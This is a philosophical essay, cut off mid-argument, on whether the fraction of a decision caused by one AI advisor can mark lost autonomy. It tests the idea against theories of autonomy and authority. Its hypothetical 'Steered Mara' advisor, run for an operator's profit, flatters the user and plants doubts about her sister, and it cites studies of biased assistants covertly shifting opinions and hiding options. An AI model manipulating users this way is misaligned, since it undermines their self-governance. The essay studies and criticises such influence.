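# Measuring how far a single AI advisor dominates the causes of a person's decision

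## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An autonomous person governs herself, deciding by values and reasons that are her own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts this with being moved by manipulative or distorting outside forces, though accounts differ on what makes a reason one's own. Taking advice does not normally threaten autonomy, because people can consult friends, doctors and lawyers and still make up their own minds. Conversational AI systems now offer advice at any hour and on any subject, and some people consult them about most of their choices. At some point asking for advice may turn into handing over the decision, and researchers have no agreed way to tell when. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, attributes this partly to the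 lack of a consensus definition of autonomy in human-AI interaction and partly to researchers' limited access to real conversations.

### The proposal

One proposal is to list everything that made a difference to a decision and work out what fraction of the total came from one AI system. This fraction is the AI share. A high share then serves as a marker of eroded autonomy, meaning an observable sign of something that can't be observed directly, as a raised temperature is a sign of infection. A high share need not itself be a loss of autonomy, but it must accompany one often enough to be worth acting on.

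Expressing an AI's influence as a fraction of the causes of a decision is attractive because a fraction looks measurable and could be compared between people or followed over months. Working it out seems to require no view about which values are good, since an assessor could find that an AI accounts for most of a decision without judging whether the decision was wise. The fraction might also rise before any harm shows, which would be useful if the harm is gradual. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher, argues in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people could lose agency without any dramatic moment, and that the loss could feel like convenience. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later the driver cannot reconstruct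 the route alone, though nothing went wrong on any particular day.

Researchers have proposed similar counts for institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humanity might lose influence through many small steps, suggests tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, note that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They propose several, including the size of the smallest group that can settle a matter and that group's mix of humans and AIs. These measures suit boards and legislatures, where one can list the members, but a private choice has no such members.

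Oberman's model is the closest formal model for a single person. At each step, the person either does what the advisor's message directs or does what they would have done anyway, and ε is the fraction of behaviour directed by the message. Messages that build reliance raise ε, and disuse lowers it. Oberman proves that if the advisor can recommend anything the person could have done unaided, a higher ε can reduce but never increase what the person can guarantee for themselves no matter what the advisor recommends.

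That does link a fraction to a loss of control, but it does not fully support the proposal. The guarantee covers the worst case, so someone who loses it but has an honest advisor may suffer no harm. ε is also a rate over many actions, whereas the AI share is supposed to describe one decision. And Oberman explicitly says that the model leaves out the driver who infers from the recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. A long conversation about a large decision leaves far more room for such a response than a driving instruction does.

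### One decision and its causes

Suppose Mara has a week to accept or decline a job abroad. She leans towards staying, and her sister wants her to stay. The salary is a reason to go. For a year Mara has consulted an AI advisor every day about most things, from meals to quarrels at work. When she describes the offer, the advisor recommends that she accept, and she does.

A causal input to her decision is anything that would have changed the decision, or its probability, had it been different. The idea behind this comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose theory opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001): a cause makes a difference, and the difference is from what would have happened without it. The mention of probability is there because few things settle a choice like Mara's outright. Her sister's phone call may have cut the chance of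 her accepting from one half to one third. Mara accepted all the same, and the call was still an input, one that pushed the other way. (Anyone computing a share has to decide what to do with inputs of that sort.)

By this definition the list of inputs is very long. It includes the salary and the advice, but also the employer's decision to make an offer, and perhaps a delayed train that gave Mara an hour to think. Causal modellers choose a few variables and hold the rest fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses the example of a gas grill, whose equations include the gas knob and the igniter but leave out oxygen, assuming there is enough of it. For Mara, a sensible short list would be her leaning, her sister, the figures and the advisor. Any fraction is then a fraction of that list, and a different list could give a different fraction.

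A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, for example that Mara would have declined if the advisor had recommended declining. On Lewis's reading, the past stays as it was up to the moment of the recommendation, including the salary, and only the recommendation changes. This rules out reasoning backward from the recommendation to the figures Mara typed in, which it depended on. Otherwise, one might infer that an advisor recommending "decline" must have had worse figures, and that those figures would have put her off anyway.

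An intervention actually makes such a change. It sets one factor to a chosen value from outside and leaves the rest of the system alone. For example, someone could intervene on the advice by intercepting the advisor's reply and substituting the opposite one. Randomised trials aim to do the same by using a coin flip, rather than the patient's circumstances, to determine who takes a drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that the change must affect the outcome only through the factor changed. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Deleting the advisor from Mara's phone would fail it, because she would lose a daily habit as well as the advice, and she might ring her sister more often. Mara also decides only once, so nobody can observe both what she did and what she would have done had the advice been different. A trial on people in her position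 gives an average that may not fit her.

Every causal claim also depends on a baseline, the alternative to which the actual situation is compared. Here the baseline could be no advice, the opposite advice, or advice from someone else, and the choice can change the answer. With no advice, Mara might have followed the salary figures and accepted anyway, but with the opposite advice she might have declined. Even "no advice" is ambiguous after a year of daily use. It could mean today's Mara with her phone switched off, or a Mara who never installed the advisor and has had a year's more practice at deciding alone. Oberman uses the person as they were at the start as the baseline, and lists as a limitation that this baseline stays fixed while unaided competence fades with disuse.

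Causes can also interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. In the gas grill, the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter setting, so turning up the gas does nothing until someone presses the igniter. Mara's case may be similar if the advisor argued that the higher salary would pay for a flight home every month. At a lower salary the argument fails, and without the argument the salary would not have swayed her, because she had not thought of the flights. There may then be no definite answer to how much of the decision came from each.

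### Effect, share and dominance

Someone who complains that "the AI decided for Mara" could have any of three quantities in mind, and they come apart.

The effect of the advice is whether, or with what probability, Mara would have chosen differently under a stated baseline. Measuring it does not require comparing the advice with other causes, and the effects of different causes need not add up to 100 per cent. If Mara would have declined without the advice, and would also have declined without the salary, then each made the whole difference to her decision.

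The AI share divides credit for a decision among its causes. Epidemiologists use a comparable figure, the attributable fraction, which is the proportion of a disease that they ascribe to a risk factor. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* recounts that people have taken estimates of about 25% for the major breast cancer risk factors to imply that the other 75% of the disease has no known cause. The paper addresses the philosophical question of whether a percentage of a disease can be "caused by" something in that sense. It draws on a distinction by Greenland and Robins between excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, and etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part. A case can be etiologic without being excess if something else would have made the patient ill anyway.

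The same can happen to Mara if, without the advisor, she would have phoned a former colleague who would have recommended the job for the same reasons. The advisor's effect is then zero against the baseline of no advice, because she accepts either way. Yet the advisor's argument persuaded her, and the colleague, whom she never called, contributed nothing. Philosophers call this pattern preemption. In Lewis's version, two assassins take aim, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. A share based on the actual course of the decision could be high even though the effect is zero.

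The advisor dominates a decision if it contributes more than any other single source, even if it contributes less than half. If it were credited with a third of Mara's decision, and her own leaning, her sister and the figures split the rest evenly, it would still rank first. Its rank also depends on how the sources are grouped. If Mara's parents shared her sister's view and an assessor counted them all as "the family", the advisor might drop to second place even though nothing about the decision had changed.

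An experiment that varies the advice and records what people choose measures the advice's effect on their choices. Calculating the advice's share of the total influence, or ranking it against other causes, requires further assumptions about those causes.

### What a workable marker needs

Medicine has long used stand-in measures. A trial may track blood pressure instead of strokes, for example, because strokes take years to appear. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) calls a stand-in "validated" only if it has a clear mechanism behind it and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients.

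The AI share must be defined precisely enough that two assessors who agree on the facts, the list of causes and the baseline arrive at the same figure. There must also be a way to obtain that figure for real decisions, since nobody can rerun Mara's week without the advisor. Finally, the marker must produce few false alarms, where the share is high although the person governed herself, and few misses, where the share is low although she did not.

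Counting those errors requires an independent verdict on at least some cases. Hospital records supply one for strokes, but for autonomy the verdict has to come from a theory of what autonomy is. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a study of people deciding with AI support, uses two common conditions: competence, which covers capacities such as planning and self-control, and authenticity, which requires that a person's values be truly hers and free of illegitimate outside influence. An assessor who applies the authenticity condition to Mara has to judge which influences on her were legitimate. Testing whether the share works as a marker therefore depends on such judgements, even if the share itself may not.

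The most obvious false alarms come from good advice that a person follows freely. Suppose Mara asks the advisor to argue both sides, checks its rent estimates against actual listings, finds the reasoning sound and accepts the job because of it. The advisor's share is high, because almost everything that changed her mind came through it. But she did not show deference, which means adopting an answer because the advisor gave it rather than because one has weighed the reasons. Reliance, the observable use of advice in a decision, could look the same whether she deferred or not. Boudreaux suggests watching the rate at which people override an AI's recommendations as a warning sign, but this measure has the same weakness, because people would also rarely override an advisor that is usually right. Losing some autonomy is also not always bad. Buijsman and colleagues describe a programmer who can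 no longer write code as well alone but writes better code with an assistant than before.

Misses are the more worrying error, and we should expect them where influence is hidden. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like AI, describes a "stealth influence" that works through framing, ordering and emotional weight. A system presents one option as the caring one, or gently repeats it until the user thinks it was her own idea. In a variant of Mara's story, she leans towards the job from the start, after a year in which the advisor kept mentioning how much she would grow abroad, and this week it offers only a neutral summary. An assessor who enters "her own leaning" and "the AI's advice" as separate inputs will attribute the advisor's earlier influence to Mara. Oberman's model allows for a similar case, in which a message deepens a person's reliance while recommending exactly what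 she would have done anyway. Measuring how far each message shifts behaviour will not detect this effect.

Influence by omission is even harder to detect. Moon and Boudreaux use the term "agenda control" for an AI that shapes which options reach the people deciding. If the advisor never mentions that Mara could ask for a six-month trial posting, the transcript will not show the influence, and she cannot report it either. A share calculated from the true counterfactuals would include it, since a longer list of options might have changed her choice. But assessors mostly have transcripts and questionnaires, and asking Mara whether she is happy with how she decided will not reveal the omission. According to *Situating Vulnerability*, a user who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement.

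## How accounts of autonomy judge a person who always follows one advisor

Whether a contented user who leaves her decisions to an AI has lost any autonomy depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Cases with the same AI share but other differences show where they disagree. Suppose there are four versions of Mara. Each gets the same job offer and the same recommendation, accepts because the advisor recommended it, and would have declined if it had recommended declining. An assessor gives the advisor the same high share in all four cases.

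- Checking Mara spent six months writing down her own first guess before every consultation. The advisor did better than she did on money and work, so she decided to follow it on those subjects, and she goes back to the record every few months.
- Drifting Mara began with recipes. She never decided to follow the advisor on anything important, but for some time now she has, and she has not thought about whether she minds.
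- Steered Mara uses an advisor whose operator earns more the more she consults it. All year it praised her for asking and planted small doubts about her sister's judgement. She noticed none of this and is sure she trusts it for good reasons.
- Speechless Mara is happy with the job and the advice, and nobody has manipulated her. When friends ask why she is going, she can only answer that the advisor recommended it. If they ask why that settles the matter, she has nothing to add.

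### Endorsing the habit of following

Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in a 1971 essay, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that moves her to act. People also have desires about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette but also want not to act on that craving. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has a "second-order volition". In Frankfurt's account, she acts of her own free will when she does what she wants to do and is moved by the desire she wants to act on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this model among the most influential accounts of what makes a motive one's own.

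Frankfurt's examples are three drug addicts, all equally unable to stop. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries to resist it, but fails. The wanton addict has no view about which of his desires he should act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt concludes that the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he could not have resisted it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

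In Mara's case, the desire to do what the advisor recommends takes the place of the craving. Checking Mara wants that desire to move her, at least on money and work, so she passes. Speechless Mara also passes, because Frankfurt allows a second-order volition to have any basis, even a capricious one. Steered Mara passes because she is glad to follow the advisor, and how she came to be glad doesn't affect the result. Drifting Mara is harder to place because it is unclear whether she has any preference about what moves her. Frankfurt accepts that a person's will can match her higher-order wishes without forethought, as when someone who wants to be kind simply is kind. If Drifting Mara has a higher-order wish like this about advice, she passes. If she has no preference at all about what moves her, she is a wanton in this part of her life, however carefully she compares flats and flights.

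In a footnote, Frankfurt describes a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt raises the case as a possible exception to a technical claim and does not pursue it. A user who resolves to do whatever her advisor recommends next year is in much the same position, since she endorses decisions before their content is settled.

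In another footnote, Frankfurt considers a case where someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both of them may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compares them to two people who flick two switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would have turned on the light. He holds that each person is fully responsible, not partly responsible. If that is right, an advisor's 80 per cent share of a decision would not leave Mara with only 20 per cent of the responsibility.

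The main problem for this account is that Steered Mara passes its test. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to love their lives, might also have effective second-order volitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) classes Frankfurt's view as "coherentist", meaning that a person governs herself if her motives agree with her own point of view, wherever that point of view came from and whatever it contains. Critics also object that the account leads to a regress. If a desire needs Mara's approval because it might not really be hers, the approval might not be hers either, and would itself need approval.

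Frankfurt first replied that a decisive commitment ends the series, because someone who commits herself without reservation has no further question to ask. In 1987 he added that a commitment is decisive if the person believes that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance. In the 1988 survey *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, Christman objects to the 1987 version with the case of a hypnotist who instructs the subject to keep endorsing the desire even after learning of the hypnosis. The appeal to satisfaction also fails for Steered Mara, who feels no restlessness because the advisor has spent a year removing the grounds for it.

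Gerald Dworkin, who worked with the same two levels of desire, added a condition that Steered Mara does not meet. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) requires that a person identify with the influences that motivate her and that the process of identifying meet certain procedural constraints. He calls this second requirement procedural independence. Christman quotes the full formula, which rules out influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Applying the requirement means separating influences that subvert a person's critical faculties from those that improve them. Steered Mara fails because the flattery and the planted doubts worked by keeping her from thinking about the advisor, whereas Checking Mara's notebook helped her think about it. Drifting Mara has not reflected on her habit, so she has not identified with it. Speechless Mara passes if she has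 considered the habit and approves of it, with or without good reasons.

Procedural independence is difficult to define, because friends also praise us and sometimes tell us that our sisters are wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is very hard to separate reasoning that confers autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the notion being explained. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, objects that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. One of Vice's examples is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who has devoted his life to serving one employer. Vice concludes that the content of a person's values matters as well as how she came to hold them. A defender of Dworkin can reply that this lets the theorist decide which lives count as self-governed, and that some people knowingly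 choose a life of service.

Dworkin also meant his conditions to apply to whole persons over time, so they limit what any figure for a single decision could establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recognises a more local use of "autonomy", in which a smoker who cannot quit may be an autonomous person who lacks autonomy about cigarettes. Mara could likewise lack autonomy about jobs and have plenty of it in other areas of her life.

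### How the habit arose

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) turns from a person's present attitudes to how those attitudes developed. It starts from the observation that no one is self-made, so an account of autonomy cannot require values free of outside causes. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, sets out Christman's conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not be due to factors that inhibit self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

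Drifting Mara's case depends on the condition "would not have resisted". The habit is her own, although she never chose it, if she would not have minded seeing the whole year laid out, from the first recipe to the job. It is not her own if seeing this would have made her delete the app in March. Two Drifting Maras with identical transcripts and identical AI shares could therefore get opposite verdicts. Steered Mara fails because her advisor's tactics inhibited the reflection that might have led her to resist. Speechless Mara can pass, since someone may reflect with minimal rationality and still be bad at explaining herself.

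Christman first stated these conditions for desires, but following an advisor is perhaps better described as a tendency. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, he accepts that the focus on desires was too narrow and hopes the model will also cover values, character traits and tendencies.

Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition applies only to reflection on how the desire developed. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require present rationality as well. Checking Mara's decision to rely on the advisor was rational when she made it, but suppose that ten years later she has made so few decisions alone that she can no longer tell good advice about a job from bad. Nothing is wrong with how she formed the habit, but Christman's amendment also requires her to be able to think sensibly about it now.

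Mele's best-known case, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two equally talented philosophers. Ann works extremely long hours because she has come to value the work over many years. Beth has thought just as carefully but values other things more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's overnight. In the morning, Beth examines her new values, approves of them and goes to work. She and Ann now have the same values and endorse them in the same way, yet Mele considers Ann autonomous in her way of life and Beth not. Checking Mara and Steered Mara could also have the same present attitudes, in which case no test of those attitudes would tell them apart.

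Cases like Beth's did not change Frankfurt's view. He argued that circumstances nobody chose shape everyone, and that a manipulator is one more such circumstance. What matters, for him, is whether the person now stands behind what she has become. Mele replies that influencing someone's judgement differs from bypassing it. An upbringing normally leaves a child able to assess what she has absorbed, and often to shed it. Beth already had considered values and the capacity to judge new ones, and the brainwashers bypassed both. Mele's answer seems right about Beth, but many cases fall between an ordinary upbringing and brainwashing. Steered Mara's advisor influenced her gradually, through true compliments and slightly unfair remarks about her sister, each of which she could have questioned.

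### Which reasons the decision responds to

Another family of accounts is based on reasons rather than approval or history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these accounts as holding that a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. All four Maras may meet this standard in one respect. If the salary had been lower, a competent advisor would have recommended declining, and each of them would have declined. Their decisions therefore respond to the facts about the job, but through the advisor's recommendations.

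Checking Mara and Steered Mara would respond differently to facts about the advisor. If it began to give bad recommendations, Checking Mara would notice from her notebook, while Steered Mara would explain the failures away. A reasons-responsive theorist who wants to distinguish them must therefore ask about Mara's reasons for following the advisor as well as her reasons for moving abroad.

The main objection is that people can govern themselves badly. In the encyclopedia's example, Othello kills Desdemona for reasons that do not hold up, but the act is still his own. Steered Mara may likewise be wrong about her advisor and still be acting on her own judgement. One reply is that someone committed to acting only on good reasons has not really authorised an act done for bad ones. That reply would count many ordinary mistakes as failures of autonomy.

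### Answering for a decision, and being able to leave

Speechless Mara has done well under the accounts so far, but Andrea Westlund's *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) explains why one might still worry about her. Westlund considers people who defer so deeply that, when asked for their reasons, they can only point back to the person they defer to. They may endorse their deference wholeheartedly, without having been brainwashed. In Westlund's view they still lack autonomy, because governing oneself requires a disposition to answer for the commitments that guide one's actions when others question them critically.

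Speechless Mara lacks that disposition. Checking Mara has it, and can show the notebook. Drifting Mara may discover that she has it when her sister asks at dinner why she does everything the app tells her, and she starts, for the first time, to think of an answer. Steered Mara may or may not have it. She can offer reasons, but if the advisor has taught her to treat her sister's questions as jealousy, she is no longer open to them.

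Westlund's requirement seems hard on shy and inarticulate people, and on anyone who refuses to explain herself to a hostile questioner. The natural reply is that Westlund requires only a disposition to explain oneself. Mara need not be eloquent or answer everyone who asks. Even a clumsy answer, such as "it's usually right about money, and I checked the rent", would be enough.

Marina Oshana's *Personal Autonomy in Society* (2006) emphasizes a person's circumstances. For Oshana, autonomy means actual control over one's life, and other people's power can take that control away even from someone who is content. On this view, a person who freely and rationally sells herself into slavery is not autonomous afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Oshana's requirement "substantive independence".

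On this view, what happens if Mara disobeys the advisor matters more than how she feels about it. If she can ignore it without being penalised, she can follow it and still control her life. If it also manages her bank account and job applications, and would make them hard to recover, then even Checking Mara's control is in doubt. Buijsman and colleagues give a real example from American medicine, a system called NarxCare that estimates whether a patient asking for opioids may be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and losing their licences, so a doctor might follow NarxCare every time while disagreeing with it.

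Critics say Oshana gives up neutrality between ways of life. If a nun who has taken a vow of obedience cannot be autonomous, the concept seems to favour one political ideal over others. The encyclopedia reports the reply that a purely procedural notion could not explain why people value autonomy. It adds that a modest substantive requirement is compatible with liberal politics if reasonable people with different outlooks could accept it.

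### When following is the rational thing to do

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the strongest case for following someone without weighing the reasons each time. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argues that an authority is normally justified by how it serves the people it directs. Under his "normal justification thesis", one party has authority over another if the second is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first party's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Such a directive is also pre-emptive, meaning that it replaces some of the reasons that bear on the matter instead of being weighed with them. Raz gives the example of two people who ask an arbitrator to settle their dispute. The arbitrator weighs their reasons, and it would defeat the purpose if they then weighed the same reasons again alongside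 the ruling.

Raz's theory explains how a high AI share can be harmless. If the advisor based its recommendation on the salary, the rent and the cost of flights, Mara would count those facts twice if she added them to the recommendation. She therefore sets them aside on purpose, and the advisor's direct share of her reasons approaches 100%. An assessor who treated that share as a sign of a problem would penalise her for using authority correctly.

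The thesis concerns what would in fact serve Mara's reasons, so a reliable advisor could satisfy it for both Drifting Mara and Checking Mara, although Checking Mara has better evidence that it does. However, Raz distinguishes legitimate authority from autonomy. He holds that an autonomous life requires adequate options and freedom from coercion and manipulation, which counts against Steered Mara's situation however good the advice is. He also excludes from legitimate authority matters on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would include marriage among these matters, while a move abroad is arguable.

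Raz answers the objection that pre-emption obliges people to follow plainly wrong directives by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. A person can reject a clear mistake without reopening the whole question. In a long sum, a missing fraction in the total might be obvious at a glance though the error is tiny, while an error of several thousand might stay hidden until someone redid the addition. For AI advice, Raz's answer depends on whether the mistakes are clear. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems mostly lack the warning signs that come with older tools. A radiologist can see that a patient moved during a scan, but a neural network can be badly wrong even when its reported confidence is high. If they are right, Mara will catch fewer of her advisor's errors than Raz's answer assumes.

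Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's idea from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). In Zagzebski's account, a person is justified in believing something on another's authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working it out herself. The belief then replaces her own reasons on the question. Mara has to make this judgement herself, so Checking Mara qualifies, but Drifting Mara and Speechless Mara do not. Steered Mara did make such a judgement, and may have been as conscientious as she could, but someone had arranged the evidence she based it on.

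Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has set her own reasons aside has no way to notice that an authority has gone wrong. Others ask why anyone should ever disregard evidence. The standard defence is that if an advisor is right more often than Mara, and she can't tell which occasions are the exceptions, she will do worse overall by overruling it whenever her own reasoning disagrees. This defence is sound on those assumptions, but it also gives Mara a reason to keep testing the advisor from time to time, to check that it is still right more often than she is.

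### Deferring on a moral question

Mara's notebook covers money and work, but suppose her real worry is whether it would be wrong to leave her sister alone to look after their mother, and the advisor tells her it would not. Many philosophers find it odd to defer to someone else on a question like this, though not on a question about rents. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), treats this oddness as something to explain. If there are moral facts, and some people judge them better than others do, it is puzzling that relying on a better judge should seem worse than relying on a good accountant.

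Alison Hills's explanation in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) is that testimony may let Mara know that leaving is permissible, but does not normally let her understand why. By understanding, Hills means being able to explain the verdict in one's own words and to reach the right verdict in similar cases. She thinks morally worthy action depends on it. By that standard, even Checking Mara falls short if all she has is the answer. She may still have chosen with full autonomy to act on a moral view that she does not understand.

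In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch replies that gaining one's own understanding can be not worth the risk to other people. He imagines someone who must take a position on a war, knows that he has supported wars he later came to think unjustified, and has a friend with a better record. If he refused to defer, he would expose strangers to a greater risk of wrongful death for the satisfaction of reasoning for himself. Enoch seems right about wars, but in Mara's case the argument needs evidence that the advisor is better than she is at judging what she owes her family, and it is hard to say what she could record in the notebook as evidence of that.

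### Recent work on AI advice

Buijsman and colleagues focus their discussion of competence on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking and notice when something is wrong. A skilled user moves between relying on a tool and examining it. Without signals that the tool is failing, she doesn't know when to switch and therefore can't tell which of her decisions serve her own aims.

The ability can also fade. They cite financial professionals who reported knowing less about their customers, and less about how to do the work unaided, as they relied more on decision support. They also cite students who gave good feedback to their peers with an AI tool and noticeably worse feedback once researchers removed it, though that study was not long-term. Checking Mara's right to rely on the advisor depends on her checks, and relying on it may slowly make her worse at checking.

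Buijsman and colleagues accept that there is little agreement about what makes a change of values authentic. They propose one minimal condition, that a person must in principle be able to become aware of the change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. Their main evidence is an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about social media with an assistant biased for or against it. Both the posts and the opinions that participants gave afterwards tended to follow the assistant's bias. Only 10 per cent of participants detected the bias when it agreed with their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it did not. The experiment covered only one topic, and failing to notice a bias does not show that a person is unable to notice it, but the results suggest that Steered Mara's ignorance would be common.

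Their remedy is to change the AI's role. They describe a breast cancer screening trial in which one radiologist and one AI system read the scans separately, and patients went on to further tests if either raised a concern. The AI could cause many of those referrals without affecting the radiologist's judgement. An advisor that waited for Mara to write down her view before giving its own would come close to the same arrangement.

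Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, offer explicit conditions for a related worry. Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to save mental effort, as when someone stores passwords on a computer. Belief offloading, as they define it, is the use of an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief that goes on to guide action. They give three conditions:

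- Dependence: the AI's output is a non-trivial causal factor in the person's coming to hold the belief.
- Commitment or action: she then endorses the belief, reasons from it or acts on it.
- Sustained conformity: her later reasoning and actions stay in line with the AI's original output.

The paper is inconsistent about how many of these are necessary. The formal definition requires all three, but according to the discussion, the first two may be enough, and the third is the point at which offloading becomes stable. This affects how cases are counted. If the first two are enough, Mara has offloaded a belief as soon as she signs the contract, but if all three are required, an assessor would have to wait months to see whether she still thinks the same way.

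Either way, the conditions do not distinguish between the four Maras, because each one's belief that she should go depends on the advisor, and each acts on that belief. The conditions would even cover the Mara who checks the advisor's reasoning and accepts it on its merits, because its output is still a non-trivial cause of her belief. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish offloading from ordinary testimony by pointing out that an AI frames and synthesises claims in ways the user would not have produced alone, but a good lawyer also does this.

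The paper's further distinction between belief delegation and offloading matters more here. In delegation, a person hands over the inquiry and keeps the final say, as in "research this; I'll decide". In offloading, she holds the belief primarily because the AI endorsed it. This is close to the difference between reliance and deference, and it depends on her grounds for the belief, which cannot be inferred from the size of the AI's contribution. Guingrich and colleagues leave the central question to future research: when does causal dependence on an AI undermine a person's standing as the one responsible for her beliefs, if she still feels autonomous?

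They also describe "non-basic" offloading, in which an earlier offloaded belief produces later ones. An assessor measuring the advisor's share of influence could easily miss this. If Mara once accepted the advisor's view of which newspapers to trust, and years later votes based on what she reads in them, the assessor may leave the advisor off the list of causes for her vote.

### What a high share means on each account

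The AI share is irrelevant for Frankfurt and other coherentists, because a person can wholeheartedly endorse her motives, or fail to, at any share from zero to one. It is also irrelevant on the incompatibilist view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as a fourth family of accounts. On this view, a person does not govern herself if events beyond her control determine her motives, so it does not matter how much of the influence comes from an AI rather than from genes or the weather. The share is also irrelevant for Raz and Zagzebski in their accounts of authority, since they expect it to be high wherever an advisor deserves to be followed.

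On most of the other accounts, the share is indirect evidence. Dworkin, Christman and Mele ask how Mara came to follow the advisor, Westlund asks whether she can answer for following it, and Buijsman and colleagues ask whether she could notice the advisor failing. Hills asks a similar question about moral understanding. A high share doesn't settle any of these questions, but it can be a reason to ask them. How good a reason depends on the mix of people who have high shares, which the philosophy doesn't establish. Acting on the share would produce mostly false alarms if nine in ten of them resemble Checking Mara, but it would be a useful warning if most resemble Steered Mara.

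The share matters in itself on fewer accounts. Oshana's comes close, because it requires Mara to have control over her own life, and an advisor that in practice settled most of her choices, and that she could not dismiss, would have that control instead. Even then, the share would have to cover much of her life, not just one week. The dependence condition for belief offloading requires a causal contribution by definition, but any non-trivial amount is enough, so a larger share makes no further difference to whether the condition is met. The share would matter most directly if autonomy simply meant being the causal source of one's own actions, because whatever the advisor contributed would then reduce Mara's autonomy.

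## The stolen wallet case and the idea of a causal source

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed in 2017 that a person acts freely only if her own decision-making capacities are the causal source of the act, meaning the cause with the strongest invariance relation to it. An invariance relation is a link between cause and effect that still holds when other things change. Their theory is about free will, but it compares a person with outside influences and picks out whichever dominates, so it is closer to the proposed marker than the accounts of autonomy are.

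### Danny, Manny and the goddess

The theory grew out of a pair of cases that Tierney and Glick retell in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*. Danny's parents conceive him in the ordinary way in 1986. Thirty years later, he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID on a deserted street, thinks about returning it, and keeps the money. He lives in a deterministic universe, where earlier events and the laws of nature make each later event certain. Manny's life matches Danny's in every detail, including the theft, but a goddess called Diana assembled the zygote that became Manny so that he would keep the money thirty years later. She could plan this because she could work out what would follow from any starting point.

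Many people feel that Manny did not act freely. Philosophers who think determinism rules out free will then argue that Danny did not act freely either, since events before his birth determined his act just as surely. Deery and Nahmias reply that the two cases differ. Each man's decision causes his theft, because an intervention that changed the decision to "return the wallet" would have prevented the theft. But Diana's plan has a stronger link to Manny's theft than his own decision has, whereas nothing in Danny's past has a stronger link to his theft than his decision has.

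They compare the strength of two causes by two conditions, which Tierney and Glick call reliability and stability:

- Reliability: with background conditions fixed, the stronger cause predicts the outcome under a wider range of interventions on that cause.
- Stability: the stronger cause predicts the outcome across a wider range of relevant changes in the background conditions.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, illustrate reliability with a world-class darts player. If she aims for the bullseye instead of the triple twenty, she hits the bullseye, so changes in her aim predict where the dart lands, whereas changes in a beginner's aim predict very little.

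Diana is a more stable cause of the theft than Manny is. Suppose that just after Manny decides to keep the money, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars, and he is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks away. His decision would then not have led to the theft. Diana would have foreseen the text and planned around it. In Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism*, Diana arranges for him to turn off his phone earlier in the day. Nobody was steering Danny's life this way, so small changes in his surroundings could have led to a different outcome.

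Diana and Manny tie on reliability. Diana's link therefore doesn't qualify as the stronger one under a strict reading of the definition, which requires a wider range on both conditions. Tierney and Glick restate the definition to allow for ties.

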